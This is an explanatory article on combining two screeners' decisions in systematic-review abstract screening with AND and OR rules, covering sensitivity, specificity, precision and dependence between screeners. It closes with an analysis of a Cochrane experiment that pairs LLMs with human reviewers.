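# Combining LLM and human screening decisions in series and in parallel

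## Yes/no screening and the two ways to combine two screeners

In a systematic review, researchers gather all the studies that meet criteria fixed in advance, appraise them, and draw conclusions from them as a whole. They start with a broad search of bibliographic databases, which can return thousands of records, each consisting of a title and usually an abstract. In title-and-abstract screening, a screener marks every record "include" or "exclude". Reviewers then read the full text of the included records and make the final decision. The screeners have traditionally been people, often two per record, but researchers now also use large language models (LLMs), programs trained on very large amounts of text that can answer questions about an abstract. When two screeners judge the same record, the team needs a rule for combining their answers, and that rule determines which of their mistakes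 remain in the combined decision.

Very few of the records are eligible. Sciurti, Migliara and colleagues (2025), in *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews*, give the counts for three published reviews. The review on vaccine literacy started with 1,757 records, sent 64 to full-text screening and included 18. The corresponding counts were 21,116, 322 and 25 for a review on a drug-resistant bacterium, and 7,693, 72 and 37 for one on vitamin supplements and COVID-19. Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues (2025), in *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, reran the searches behind all 23 reviews in one issue of the database of Cochrane, an international organisation that produces and sets standards for reviews of health evidence. The searches returned between 189 and 20,319 records per review, and each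 review included between 0 and 31. Across all 23 reviews, about one record in 440 was eligible.

Including an ineligible record wastes reading time. *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews* (Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues, 2020) cites estimates of 0.9 minutes per reviewer for an abstract and 7 minutes for a full text, so two reviewers would spend about a quarter of an hour reading a full text that they then exclude. Excluding an eligible study at the abstract stage is more serious, because no later stage routinely corrects the mistake and the study never enters the synthesis. For this reason, Sanghera and colleagues counted a model's repeated error messages or unreadable answers as "include". Cochrane (2022) similarly advises human screeners in its training slides to remove obviously irrelevant studies "but be inclusive".

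A missed study does not always change a review's conclusions. Waffenschmidt, Knelangen and colleagues (2019), in *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews*, found seven cases in which researchers had rerun a meta-analysis (the statistical pooling of results) without the studies that a lone screener had missed. The findings changed substantially in three cases, all involving the same relatively inexperienced reviewer, who had missed 11 of 19 studies in one review. In the other four, the screener had missed two studies at most, and the effect was negligible or nil. Waffenschmidt and colleagues also note that a team may recover a missed study from reference lists or trial registries. But a screener reading an abstract cannot know whether missing that study would be harmless, so it makes sense to treat a miss as the worse error.

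### Counting the errors

Suppose a search returns 1,000 records, of which 20 are eligible by the reference standard, meaning the decisions an evaluator treats as true when counting a screener's errors. The reference standard is usually the list of studies in a finished review. Two screeners each judge all 1,000 records without seeing the other's answers. The counts are invented, but the proportions are roughly realistic.

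| First screener | Second screener | Eligible records | Ineligible records | Result in series (AND) | Result in parallel (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| include | include | 13 | 19 | include | include |
| include | exclude | 3 | 79 | exclude | include |
| exclude | include | 2 | 30 | exclude | include |
| exclude | exclude | 2 | 852 | exclude | exclude |
| Total | | 20 | 980 | | |

Take the first screener alone. The top two rows hold this screener's includes: 16 eligible records, which are true positives, and 98 ineligible ones, which are false positives. The next two rows hold the excludes: 4 eligible records, or false negatives, and 882 ineligible ones, or true negatives. Three rates describe the screener's performance and a fourth describes the pile of records:

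- Sensitivity, also known as recall, is the share of eligible records that the screener includes: 16 of 20, or 80%.
- Specificity is the share of ineligible records that the screener excludes: 882 of 980, or 90%.
- Precision is the share of included records that are eligible: 16 of 114, or 14%.
- Prevalence is the share of all records that are eligible: 20 of 1,000, or 2%.

The second screener is a little stricter, with a sensitivity of 75%, a specificity of 95% and a precision of 23%.

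Low prevalence makes some of these numbers misleading on their own. Even with a specificity of 90%, six out of every seven records that the first screener passes are ineligible, because ineligible records outnumber eligible ones by 49 to 1. A screener who excluded everything would be right about 98% of the records but would miss every eligible one.

Sensitivity also depends on the reference standard, so a sensitivity figure is hard to interpret without knowing which standard was used. Sciurti and colleagues counted errors twice, once against the records that the original reviewers had passed at the abstract stage and once against those they kept after reading the full text. In the review of the drug-resistant bacterium, 322 records are eligible under the first standard and only 25 under the second.

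### The two rules

In a series combination (logical AND), a record goes forward only if both screeners include it. Only the records in the first row of the table meet this condition, 13 eligible and 19 ineligible. Sensitivity falls to 65%, specificity rises to 98%, and the team has 32 full texts to read, 41% of them eligible.

A parallel combination (OR) keeps a record if either screener includes it. This keeps the first three rows, which hold 18 eligible and 128 ineligible records, so the team has 146 full texts to read. Sensitivity is 90%, specificity 87% and precision 12%.

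Either screener can exclude a record alone under AND, while under OR a record is excluded only if both screeners reject it. The two rules therefore give different results only when the screeners disagree, as in the second and third rows of the table.

Both rules exclude every record in the fourth row. Two of these records are joint misses, meaning they are eligible but both screeners excluded them. They have the same two yes/no answers as the row's 852 ineligible records, so no rule based only on those answers can include the two without also including the 852.

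In a working review, records that both reviewers wrongly exclude also go undetected. Wang and colleagues examined 25 reviews from one American centre, covering 139,467 records, in which one reviewer's "include" was enough to send a record to full text. On average, 18% of records went to full text and 5.5% ended up in the review. The researchers could check each reviewer's answers against the final list, but they note as a limitation that they couldn't assess mistakes made by both reviewers, because a record that both had excluded never reached that list.

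### A decision rule is not an order of work

"Series" and "parallel" come from diagnostic testing, where they have two meanings. Sanghera and colleagues use them for the decision rule, as above. So does the manual page for *rsu.dxtest*, a function in an epidemiology software package, where a subject counts as positive in series if both tests are positive and in parallel if at least one is. Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, uses the words for timing. Parallel tests take place at about the same time and serial tests one after the other, and a doctor may combine the results of either kind with AND or OR. A reader who applies Radiopaedia's meaning of "serial" to a screening paper may expect the wrong errors, because serial tests combined with OR raise sensitivity, while a series combination in the first sense lowers it.

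The order of work affects cost but not which records are kept, provided that each screener would give the same answers either way. Radiopaedia writes the formulas for the two timings differently, but they reduce to the same values. From here on, "series" means AND and "parallel" means OR, whichever screener goes first.

Confusion is most likely when the second screener sees only what the first has included. This workflow follows the AND rule, though a team may describe it as double-checking or as human oversight of a machine. In the table's example, the first screener passes 114 records, and the second reads those and keeps 32, the same 32 that AND produced when both screeners read everything. The second screener never sees the other 886 records and so cannot recover the four eligible ones among them. The first screener is a pre-filter whose exclusions are final. Sanghera and colleagues likewise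 classify an LLM that screens ahead of human reviewers as working in series, with the risk that nobody can recover the eligible studies it discards.

If the first screener instead passes on only its excludes, the second screener reads 886 records and restores 32 of them, 2 eligible and 30 not. Added to the first screener's 114 includes, these make 146, the same result as the OR rule, even though the screeners worked in sequence. Reviewers who are short of time often work this way. *Paper 2*, a guide to performing rapid reviews, advises having a second person screen all excluded studies if time and resources allow. In *Successful ingredients of effective Collaborative Care programs in low- and middle-income countries*, one author read each abstract and a second author checked every exclusion. *Impact of Prehospital Care on Outcomes in Sepsis* applied the same rule but required more reading,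 because two people read everything independently and the team rejected only the records that both had excluded.

Many teams follow neither rule strictly. Covidence's *Best practice guidelines for abstract screening*, written by the maker of a widely used screening program, describes the usual set-up. Two votes of "yes" or "maybe" move a record to full text, two votes of "no" remove it, and a split vote goes to a separate list for the team to resolve by discussion or through another member. Resolving split votes is called adjudication, and its results must lie between those of the two rules. In the table, adjudicators would have 114 split records to settle, 5 of them eligible, and would end with between 13 and 18 eligible records, depending on how well they judged. "Two reviewers screened independently" is therefore an incomplete description, because it leaves out what happened to the split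 votes.

### Why reviews use two people

Cochrane's *Selecting studies to include in the review (C39-C42)* requires at least two people, working independently, to decide whether each study meets the criteria, to reduce mistakes and the chance that one person's biases shape the selection. This requirement covers the final decision, normally made on full texts. For the first pass through titles and abstracts, Cochrane calls a second person desirable but not mandatory. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* reports that using a single reviewer cuts screening time by about 60%.

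For a long time there was little evidence on how many studies a single screener misses. Waffenschmidt and colleagues note that the handbooks recommending two reviewers mostly relied on one study from 2002, which had four reviewers and one review topic. Their own search found four evaluations in total, covering nine reviewers and 23 single screenings. The median share of studies missed was 5%, with a range of 0 to 58%. The median was 3% for the six experienced reviewers and 13% for the other three. With so few reviewers, these figures reflect the individuals as much as they reflect single screening itself.

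*Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* (Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial that used many screeners to average out the differences between individuals. Later papers, including Sanghera and colleagues', quote its sensitivity figures of about 87% for one human reviewer and 97% for two. The trial recruited through Cochrane Crowd, an online platform where volunteers help to classify research. Its conference poster, *Single-reviewer abstract screening misses 13% of relevant studies*, reports that 491 people volunteered and 280 of them, from 60 countries, met the entry criteria. After a training exercise, each participant received 100 abstracts to judge against set criteria. Participants were randomly assigned a topic, with 159 screening for a review of a drug treatment and 121 for a review in public health. Together they made 24,942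 decisions on 2,000 abstracts, about 12 per abstract, and the decisions of the two published reviews served as the reference standard.

Screening by one reviewer had a sensitivity of 86.6% (95% confidence interval 80.6% to 91.2%), and screening by two had 97.5% (95.1% to 98.8%). Specificity fell from 79.2% to 68.7%, which fits the parallel rule, where a record is kept if either reviewer includes it. If both had to include it (the AND rule), a second reviewer could only have excluded more records, so specificity could not have fallen. The trial therefore supports using two reviewers when either can keep a record. It would be a mistake to cite the 97.5% for a workflow in which the second reviewer checks only the records the first one included.

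Reviewers were randomly assigned to topics and abstracts, not to working alone or in pairs, so "randomized" describes the comparison between topics better than the comparison between one reviewer and two. The topic also seems to matter. In *The accuracy of single- versus dual-reviewer abstract screening*, an earlier meeting abstract with slightly different totals, Gartlehner and Affengruber (2020) report that single reviewers missed 16% of the relevant studies in the public health review and 9% in the drug review. The drug review accepted only randomized trials, while the public health review also accepted non-randomized studies, which may be harder to recognise from an abstract. Gartlehner and Affengruber detected no significant effect of experience or domain knowledge on the correctness of decisions. In contrast, Waffenschmidt and colleagues found a gap between more and less experienced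 reviewers, but it depends on three less experienced people, one of whom did unusually badly.

At the trial's rates, one reviewer screening the search of 1,000 records with 20 eligible would miss between two and three eligible studies and pass about 204 ineligible records. Two reviewers in parallel would miss, on average, one study in every two such searches and pass about 307 ineligible records. The second person recovers about two studies. At the reading speeds that Wang and colleagues cite, this adds 15 hours of abstract screening and about 100 full texts, which would take each person who reads them about 12 hours in total.

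## What each rule guarantees for sensitivity, specificity and precision

In the Cochrane Crowd trial, adding a second reviewer raised sensitivity and lowered specificity. When either screener can keep a record (the OR rule), adding a second screener can never lower sensitivity or raise specificity, however bad the screeners are and however often they make the same mistakes. When both must agree to keep a record (the AND rule), adding a second screener can never raise sensitivity or lower specificity. The size of these changes depends on how much the two screeners' decisions overlap. Precision can rise or fall under either rule.

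### Limits that hold for any two screeners

AND keeps only records that both screeners included, so it never keeps more eligible records than either does alone. OR keeps every record that either included, so it never keeps fewer. Sensitivity is the share of eligible records kept, so AND is at most as sensitive as the less sensitive screener, and OR is at least as sensitive as the more sensitive one.

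The same argument works for ineligible records, except that including one is a mistake. AND is therefore at least as specific as the more specific screener, and OR is at most as specific as the less specific one. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) lists all four inequalities. In the medical literature it reviews, OR is also called "believe the positive" and AND is called "believe the negative".

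These limits hold even for a useless screener. If a coin toss replaced the second screener in the earlier example of 1,000 records, it would recover, on average, two of the four eligible records that the first screener missed. Sensitivity under OR would rise from 80% to 90%, as it did with the real second screener. But the coin would also bring back half of the 882 ineligible records that the first screener had excluded, so the team would have to read 557 full texts instead of 146. A rise in sensitivity under OR is therefore evidence of the second screener's skill only if specificity also stays high.

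### What one rule gains, the other loses

Among the eligible records, let *a* be the number that both screeners include, *b* the number that only the first includes, *c* the number that only the second includes, and *d* the number that neither includes. The first screener finds *a* + *b* records and the second finds *a* + *c*, which makes 2*a* + *b* + *c* in total. AND finds *a* and OR finds *a* + *b* + *c*, which comes to the same total. Dividing by the number of eligible records, and writing Se for sensitivity, gives

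Se(AND) + Se(OR) = Se₁ + Se₂

For specificity (Sp), let the same letters count ineligible records. The first screener correctly excludes *c* + *d* and the second *b* + *d*, while AND excludes *b* + *c* + *d* and OR excludes *d*. The totals again match, so

Sp(AND) + Sp(OR) = Sp₁ + Sp₂

In the example, the two screeners have sensitivities of 80% and 75%. Combining them with OR gives 90%, which is 10 percentage points above the more sensitive screener, and combining them with AND gives 65%, which is 10 points below the less sensitive one. These two differences are always equal because the sensitivities under OR and AND add up to the same total as the screeners' individual sensitivities, here 155%. Two screeners who find different eligible records therefore make a good parallel pair (OR) but a poor series pair (AND).

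The identity can also be used to estimate how the Cochrane Crowd volunteers would have done under AND. In the trial, sensitivity was 86.6% for one reviewer and 97.5% for two in parallel, so two in series would have had a sensitivity of about 2 × 86.6 − 97.5 = 75.7%. The same calculation gives a specificity of about 89.7%. Both estimates assume that the pairs drew evenly on the same reviewers as the single-reviewer figures. If so, a team that required both reviewers to include a study would miss about five of 20 eligible studies, nearly twice as many as a single reviewer.

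Because no sensitivity can exceed 100%, the identity also means that AND's sensitivity cannot fall below Se₁ + Se₂ − 1. Broemeling (2011), in *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias*, credits Pepe with this limit and its counterpart for OR, whose false-positive rate (1 minus specificity) cannot exceed the sum of the two screeners' rates. If the screeners' sensitivities are 80% and 75%, the combined sensitivity is between 55% and 75% for AND, and between 80% and 100% for OR. The overlap determines where the values fall within those ranges.

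### Calculating the overlap

Many calculations avoid the question of overlap by assuming conditional independence. Newman and Kohn's textbook chapter *Multiple tests and multivariable decision rules* (2018) explains that, for two medical tests, this means knowing one result does not help predict the other, either among people who have the disease or among people who do not. The probability that both tests detect a case is then the product of their sensitivities. Ausvet's online calculator, *Sensitivity and specificity of two tests used in parallel or series*, uses the formulas in the middle column below.

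| | Under conditional independence | With any degree of dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Se(AND) | Se₁ × Se₂ | Se₁ × Se₂ + cₑ |
| Se(OR) | 1 − (1 − Se₁)(1 − Se₂) | 1 − (1 − Se₁)(1 − Se₂) − cₑ |
| Sp(AND) | 1 − (1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂) | 1 − (1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂) − cᵢ |
| Sp(OR) | Sp₁ × Sp₂ | Sp₁ × Sp₂ + cᵢ |

The right-hand column adds a covariance for each group, cₑ for eligible records and cᵢ for ineligible ones. The covariance cₑ is the share of eligible records that both screeners include, minus the share they would both include if their decisions were independent. Each screener's own sensitivity is fixed, so when cₑ is positive, fewer eligible records are included by only one screener, and the share that both exclude also rises by cₑ. A positive cₑ therefore raises the sensitivity of AND and lowers that of OR by the same amount. A positive cᵢ lowers the specificity of AND and raises that of OR, because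 when the screeners make the same false positives, AND removes fewer of them and OR adds fewer.

*Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests* (Dendukuri and Joseph, 2001) gives the range a covariance can take. The upper limit for cₑ is the lower sensitivity minus the product of the two, where the weaker screener finds nothing that the stronger one missed. If the two sensitivities add up to at least 100%, the lower limit is −(1 − Se₁)(1 − Se₂), where the screeners never miss the same relevant record. In the example of 1,000 records, cₑ is 0.05, within a possible range of −0.05 to 0.15.

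### A worked example with real counts

Newman and Kohn reproduce results from 5,556 fetuses that had two ultrasound checks for trisomy 21 (Down syndrome). One check was positive if the layer of fluid at the back of the neck measured at least 3.5 mm, and the other if the nasal bone was absent. A chromosome test was the reference standard for every fetus.

| Neck fluid | Nasal bone | Trisomy 21 | Normal chromosomes |
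|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 158 | 36 |
| positive | negative | 54 | 442 |
| negative | positive | 71 | 93 |
| negative | negative | 50 | 4,652 |
| Total | | 333 | 5,223 |

The neck check found 212 of the 333 cases, a sensitivity of 63.7%, and the nasal-bone check found 229, or 68.8%. If the checks were independent, both would be positive in 63.7% × 68.8% = 43.8% of cases. Both were positive in 158 cases, or 47.4%, so the covariance cₑ is about 0.037. For the OR rule, the independence formula gives a sensitivity of 88.7%. Subtracting cₑ gives 85.0%, which matches the 283 cases that at least one check detected.

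The specificities were 90.8% for the neck check and 97.5% for the nasal-bone check. If the checks were independent, 88.6% of the normal fetuses would have been negative on both. The actual figure was 89.1%, so cᵢ is about 0.005. OR therefore has a specificity of 89.1%. AND has a specificity of 99.3% instead of the 99.8% that independence predicts, so it produced 36 false positives instead of 12.

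*Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that positive dependence also makes the second test more sensitive among people who were positive on the first and less sensitive among those who were negative. The nasal-bone check detected 75% of the cases that the neck check had found but only 59% of those it had missed. This matters to a review team whose second screener reads only the records that the first one excluded. In the example of 1,000 records, the second screener has an overall sensitivity of 75% but recovers only two of the four eligible records that the first one excluded.

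A covariance that looks negligible can account for most of the joint misses. The manual page for *rsu.dxtest* gives an example of two tests for a salmon disease, with sensitivities of 78.4% and 92.6%, and describes their covariance of 0.035 among infected fish as small. Under independence, both tests would have missed about three of the 176 infected fish. They missed nine, so the sensitivity of OR was 94.9% instead of 98.4%. Among the uninfected fish the covariance was −0.001, so two tests can be dependent in one group and nearly independent in the other.

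Fanshawe and colleagues express the same dependence as a correlation, which is the covariance rescaled to run between −1 and 1. They consider a stool test for bowel cancer with a sensitivity of 90%, taken twice, with either positive result counting. They predict a combined sensitivity of 99.0% with no correlation, 94.5% with a correlation of 0.5 and 92.2% with 0.75. They then looked at patients who had taken the test twice, ten of whom had cancer. The first test found nine of the ten. The second found eight of those nine and missed the same patient the first had missed, so repeating the test left sensitivity at 90%. With only ten cancers, the 95% confidence interval runs from 60% to 98%, so a useful gain remains possible.

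The correlation among these ten patients was 0.67, the highest possible between a test that finds nine cases in ten and one that finds eight. Only two tests with equal sensitivities can have a correlation of 1. The second screener may therefore add nothing even when the correlation is well below 1, so the count of joint misses is a safer guide.

### Precision falls when eligible records are rare

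Unlike sensitivity and specificity, precision mixes eligible and ineligible records, so it also depends on how many there are of each. If π is the prevalence, a screener correctly includes a share π × Se of all records and wrongly includes a share (1 − π) × (1 − Sp). It follows that

Precision = π × Se / [π × Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp)]

The same relation is easier to use as a ratio of eligible to ineligible records:

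eligible : ineligible among the includes = π/(1 − π) × Se/(1 − Sp)

The last factor, Se/(1 − Sp), is the positive likelihood ratio. It measures how much richer in eligible records the included pile is than the search results. *Assessing the gain in diagnostic performance when combining two diagnostic tests* (Macaskill, Walter and colleagues, 2002) recommends likelihood ratios for comparing a combined test with one of its component tests, because they account for the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity.

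The table applies the formula to the example of 1,000 records, where prevalence is 2%, and to three other prevalences. The last column uses the average across the 23 Cochrane reviews described earlier.

| | Likelihood ratio | Precision at 50% prevalence | At 10% | At 2% | At 1 in 440 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First screener | 8.0 | 89% | 47% | 14% | 1.8% |
| Second screener | 15.0 | 94% | 63% | 23% | 3.3% |
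| AND | 33.5 | 97% | 79% | 41% | 7.1% |
| OR | 6.9 | 87% | 43% | 12% | 1.5% |

When half the records are eligible, all four options look good and the choice of rule hardly affects precision. When only one in 440 is eligible, even the AND rule passes 13 ineligible records for every eligible one. To reach 50% precision at that prevalence, a screener who found every eligible record would need a specificity of 99.8%, wrongly including only one in every 439 ineligible records.

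The same effect appears in real data from breast screening. In the mammography study that *Binary diagnostic tests* uses as an example, the test detected 87% of the cancers and correctly cleared 97% of the women without cancer. But only about six women in a thousand had cancer, so precision was just 13.9% (629 of the 4,514 women with a positive mammogram had cancer).

The table assumes that a screener's sensitivity and specificity stay the same as prevalence changes, which may not be true. Newman and Kohn describe a study of a urine test for infection in 366 adults. Among patients whose symptoms already made an infection likely, the test had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 42%. Among the others, its sensitivity was 56% and its specificity was 78%. Something similar could happen in abstract screening, since a very broad search adds many records that are obviously off topic and easy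 to exclude. Specificity would then rise as prevalence fell, and precision would fall less steeply than in the table.

### Why precision can move either way

Textbooks usually teach that AND raises precision and OR lowers it. Both happen in the example of 1,000 records, but neither is guaranteed.

Suppose a search returns 10 eligible records. Each screener finds 8 of them, with 6 in common. Both also include the same 20 ineligible records.

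| | Eligible records included | Ineligible records included | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either screener alone | 8 | 20 | 8/28 = 29% |
| AND | 6 | 20 | 6/26 = 23% |
| OR | 10 | 20 | 10/30 = 33% |

AND discards four eligible records that only one screener included, and it removes no false positives. OR keeps those four records and adds no false positives. OR therefore has higher sensitivity and precision than AND, and the same specificity. This reverses the textbook pattern for precision, in which AND raises it and OR lowers it.

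AND has higher precision than the first screener if, among the records the first screener includes, the second also includes a larger share of the eligible ones than of the ineligible ones. In the example of 1,000 records, the second screener also includes 13 of the 16 eligible records that the first one includes (81%) and 19 of the 98 ineligible ones (19%), so precision rises. In the counterexample, it also includes 6 of 8 eligible records and all 20 ineligible ones, so precision falls. For AND to be more precise than both screeners, the condition must also hold with their roles swapped. The condition does not depend on prevalence, so the rarity of eligible records alone cannot change whether AND raises or lowers precision.

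AND can be less precise than either screener alone even when their false positives overlap only partly. If the two screeners in the counterexample shared 15 of their 20 false positives, AND would have the same precision as either alone, 28.6%. If they shared 16, AND's precision would be lower, at 6/22, or 27%, and OR's would be higher, at 10/34, or 29.4%.

Both directions reverse together because the sum identity also applies to counts. The number of eligible records AND includes plus the number OR includes equals the sum of the two screeners' numbers, and the same is true of ineligible records. If the screeners have equal precision, the average precision of the two rules, weighted by the number of records each includes, must equal that precision, so if one rule's precision is higher, the other's must be lower.

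If the screeners' decisions are conditionally independent given a record's true eligibility, the second screener includes eligible records at a rate of Se₂ and ineligible ones at a rate of 1 − Sp₂, whatever the first screener decided. AND therefore gives higher precision than either screener alone as long as each is more likely to include an eligible record than an ineligible one, which is a very weak requirement.

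If two screeners are independent and both better than chance, OR can be more precise than the less precise screener but never more precise than both. OR is more precise than the first screener if the records that the second one adds contain a higher proportion of eligible records than the first one's own includes. This can happen when the second screener is much more precise. In the trisomy data, the nasal-bone check added 71 cases and 93 false positives to those of the neck check. True cases made up 43% of these additions, compared with 31% of the neck check's own positives, so OR had a precision of 33%, still far below the nasal-bone check's 64%.

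Even where AND raises precision, assuming independence can greatly overstate the gain. In *Performance Assessment of Coupled Tests*, Chiecchio, Malvano and colleagues (1994) studied two blood tests for related thyroid hormones in 112 people with an underactive thyroid and 441 with a normal one. The specificity of AND was 99.8% when calculated assuming independence, but 98.6% when measured. They also calculated precision for a population with 81 healthy people per patient, a prevalence of about 1.2%. The precision of AND was 73.5% assuming independence, but only 35.1% (95% limits 22.6% to 62.4%) using the measured rates. That is still about twice the precision of either test alone, which is 14% for one and 16% for the other by the formula above. For OR, the two figures were much closer, at 11.6% assuming independence and 10.0% using the measured rates.

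Chiecchio and colleagues think that the correlation of only 0.28 between hormone levels in healthy people did not describe those with extreme values, who produce the false positives. False positives may therefore coincide more often than the correlation suggests. Similarly, two screeners who seem to agree only loosely on ineligible records overall could still wrongly include the same ones. The number of false positives under AND depends on how both screeners treat the few ineligible records that look eligible.

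### The older literature on dependent tests

Medical statisticians worked out most of these results between the late 1970s and the 1990s. According to the history by Fanshawe and colleagues, Politser explored numerically in 1982 how correlation changes the performance of AND and OR. Vacek introduced the covariance terms in 1985, and later authors have often used them. Around the same time, Hershey and colleagues showed that a second test makes the procedure worse for some combinations of accuracy, dependence and costs. Marshall examined precision in *The Predictive Value of Simple Rules for Combining Two Diagnostic Tests* (1989). Fanshawe and colleagues cite this paper to show that precision usually changes in the expected direction under each rule, but may not when the two tests are highly correlated and the correlation differs between people with and without the disease. The counterexample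 above is an extreme case, with a negative covariance among the eligible records and the largest possible positive covariance among the ineligible ones.

Much of the later work addresses the harder case where no reliable reference standard exists. Dendukuri and Joseph describe 162 Cambodian refugees in Canada who had two tests for a parasitic worm. A stool examination was positive in 40 of them and a blood test in 125. The four counts from two yes/no tests can determine only three unknown quantities, but there are at least five to estimate: the prevalence, two sensitivities and two specificities. Including the two covariances makes seven. Infinitely many combinations of values fit the data equally well, and a larger sample would not help. Similarly, a table of how often two screeners agree is not enough to calculate how many eligible records both missed.

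In simulations, *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) found that ignoring dependence generally caused little bias in statistical models fitted without a perfect reference standard, even when a shared influence had a moderate effect on both tests. This does not show that multiplying two miss rates gives a good estimate of joint misses. In the salmon data, the product was too low by a factor of three.

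When a reference standard exists, Fanshawe and colleagues ask researchers to publish the cross-tabulated results of both tests, separately for people with and without the disease. Readers can then use those eight counts to calculate the sensitivity, specificity and precision of either rule without assuming anything about independence. If a study reports only each test's own accuracy, they suggest trying a range of plausible correlations between the tests and checking how much the results change.

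## The Cochrane experiment on pairs of LLMs and human reviewers

Sanghera and colleagues tested both rules on the same records, pairing LLMs with each other and with human reviewers. Sixty-six pairs found every eligible record, all using the parallel rule (OR). GPT-3.5 Turbo probably accounts for all 66, because it found every eligible record on its own.

### Records, screeners and pairs

The repeated searches for the 23 Cochrane reviews returned 128,299 records. Sanghera and colleagues removed the 8,604 that had no abstract, which a team conducting a real review could not do, and kept 119,695. The reference standard was each review's final list of included studies. The counts for the 23 reviews add up to 271 eligible records.

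Running every model with every prompt on the full set would have been expensive, so the researchers first built a development set of 800 records. It contained all 271 eligible records and 529 ineligible ones, 23 chosen at random from each review. They call this set balanced, although only a third of its records are eligible, compared with one in 440 in the full set.

They tested six LLMs: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic and Llama 3 70B from Meta. Each prompt gave the model the review's title and inclusion criteria, without worked examples. Five versions of the prompt, labelled "none", "mild", "moderate", "heavy" and "extreme", differed in how strongly they pushed the model towards including a record. A sixth version showed the model only the record's title. This made 36 combinations of model and prompt, and each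 one screened the development set three times. Three researchers, identified as Alpha, Bravo and Charlie, screened the same 800 records.

The researchers then combined these decisions in six configurations, three in series and three in parallel, according to the preprint by Sanghera and colleagues. Under each rule, one pair was two LLMs, another was an LLM and a person, and the third was presumably two people.

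For the full set, the researchers kept one prompt per model, usually the one with the highest balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity). For GPT-3.5, they chose the "heavy" prompt instead because it had found every eligible record. They dropped GPT-4 Turbo because GPT-4o was better and cheaper. They tested all ten pairs of the five remaining models under both rules. Screening 119,695 abstracts by hand would have taken too long, so they tested human-LLM pairs only on the development set.

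The full set tests specificity and precision on a realistic mix of records, but it is not a new test of sensitivity, because its 271 eligible records are the same ones the researchers had used to choose the prompts. GPT-3.5 found all 271, as it had before.

### Results for single screeners

| Screener | Prompt | Sensitivity, 800 records | Specificity, 800 records | Precision, 800 records | Sensitivity, full set | Specificity, full set | Precision, full set |
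|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | – | 74.5% | 96.2% | 91.0% | – | – | – |
| Bravo | – | 72.0% | 96.4% | 91.1% | – | – | – |
| Charlie | – | 77.5% | 95.5% | 89.7% | – | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | heavy | 100% | 39.3% | 45.8% | 100% | 41.9% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | extreme | 60.5% | 97.5% | 92.7% | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | extreme | 91.1% | 89.6% | 81.8% | 90.4% | 94.9% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | heavy | 76.0% | 94.3% | 87.3% | 75.6% | 97.6% | 6.8% |
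| Llama 3 70B | none | 87.1% | 67.5% | 57.8% | 84.1% | 77.6% | 0.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | none | 81.9% | 96.6% | 92.5% | 82.3% | 98.2% | 9.6% |

On the development set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had higher sensitivity, specificity and precision than any of the three human reviewers. But the reviewers were a weak comparison group. Their sensitivities of 72% to 78% are well below the 86.6% for single reviewers in the Cochrane Crowd trial, and Sanghera and colleagues describe them in the preprint as non-experts. The models also had an advantage, because the table shows each one with a prompt that the researchers chose from six after seeing the results on the same records.

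Precision fell sharply on the full set, as the formula in the previous section predicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's precision fell from 92.5% to 9.6%, even though its sensitivity hardly changed and its specificity rose slightly. Specificity rose for all five models, probably because most of the full set comes from very broad searches, which return many records that are easy to exclude. Each of those searches supplied only 23 ineligible records to the development set.

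The wording of the prompt had a large effect. More lenient prompts led the models to include more records, which raised sensitivity and tended to lower precision. Adam, Abosabie and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses*, found the same trade-off with 515 prompts, three open models and four medical reviews. Sensitivity averaged 83.6%, but the averages for individual prompts ranged from 35.6% to 98.8%. The same model can therefore screen strictly or leniently depending on the prompt, so a team can't look up a single sensitivity for it.

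GPT-3.5 with the "heavy" prompt was very lenient, including 321 of the 529 ineligible records in the development set and about 69,400 of the 119,424 in the full set.

### Where the 66 perfect pairs came from

A parallel pair is at least as sensitive as its better screener. GPT-3.5 with the "heavy" prompt had perfect sensitivity on its own, so every parallel pair that included it necessarily did too.

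Sanghera and colleagues report 66 pairs with perfect sensitivity, 6 of an LLM and a person and 60 of two LLMs. These totals suggest that two screeners had perfect sensitivity alone. They would result if two of the six GPT-3.5 prompts found every eligible record and no other combination of model and prompt did. Those two would form 2 × 3 = 6 perfect pairs with the three people and 2 × 30 = 60 with the other five models under all six prompts, provided that the researchers did not pair a model with itself. The article names only the most precise of the 66 pairs, so this explanation remains an inference. If it is correct, no two imperfect screeners reached 100% sensitivity by finding each other's misses.

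The most precise perfect pairs support this reading. Eleven of them shared the top precision of 45.8%, which is also the precision of GPT-3.5 alone. GPT-3.5's partner was another LLM in ten of these pairs and Bravo in the eleventh. GPT-3.5 included 592 records, 271 of them eligible, and one more false positive would have lowered its precision to 45.7%. Assuming that the researchers used the same GPT-3.5 run for both figures, the partners cannot have added any records, eligible or not, so each pair made the same 800 decisions as GPT-3.5 alone.

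Sanghera and colleagues also point out that every perfect pair was more precise than the original Cochrane reviewers, whose precision was 23.5%. That comparison is misleading because the reviewers worked at the natural prevalence and the pairs at a prevalence of 34%. Including all 800 records in the development set would have given perfect sensitivity and a precision of 33.9%, which is also higher than the Cochrane reviewers' precision. In the preprint, they caution that the original reviewers had screened far more abstracts.

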